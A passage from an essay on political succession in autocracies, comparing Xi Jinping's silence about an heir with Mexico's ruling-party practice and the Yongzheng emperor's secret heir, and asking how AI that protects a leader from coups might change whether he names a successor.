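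Xi also gains from uncertainty about who will succeed him. EFE quotes researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute who argue that delay preserves his authority, whereas naming an heir would empower a subordinate he could not fully control. While the choice remains open, several ambitious colleagues can each hope to succeed him. Sharman describes how Mexico's ruling party used this kind of ambiguity. Each president kept three or four ministers in apparent contention and revealed his choice as late as possible, so the losers had little time to react. The party managed 11 peaceful transfers between 1934 and 2000. But Mexican presidents left office on a fixed date and normally lived to announce their choice, whereas Xi has no fixed date and could have a stroke before naming an heir.

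China's Yongzheng emperor tried to solve this problem in the eighteenth century by choosing his heir in secret and leaving the name to be revealed at his death. Software could similarly store a successor's encrypted credentials and release them when several officials confirmed that the leader had died. An heir who did not know he was the heir could not build a following or plot to inherit early. He might therefore lack the power base that Meng's vice-presidents had, although immediate command of the machines could partly make up for this. The leader would still have to trust the engineers not to read the name or change it.

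Existing research suggests two possible effects on succession if AI makes a leader safer from coups. Sharman's argument implies that he could name an heir at less risk. But if leaders name heirs mainly to protect themselves, he would have less need of one. A leader who cares mostly about his own tenure seems more likely to go without an heir, since he will not be there for the struggle to succeed him. Yang points out, however, that the safety of Xi's family and loyalists may depend on who comes next, which gives Xi a reason to settle the succession privately even if he never announces an heir.
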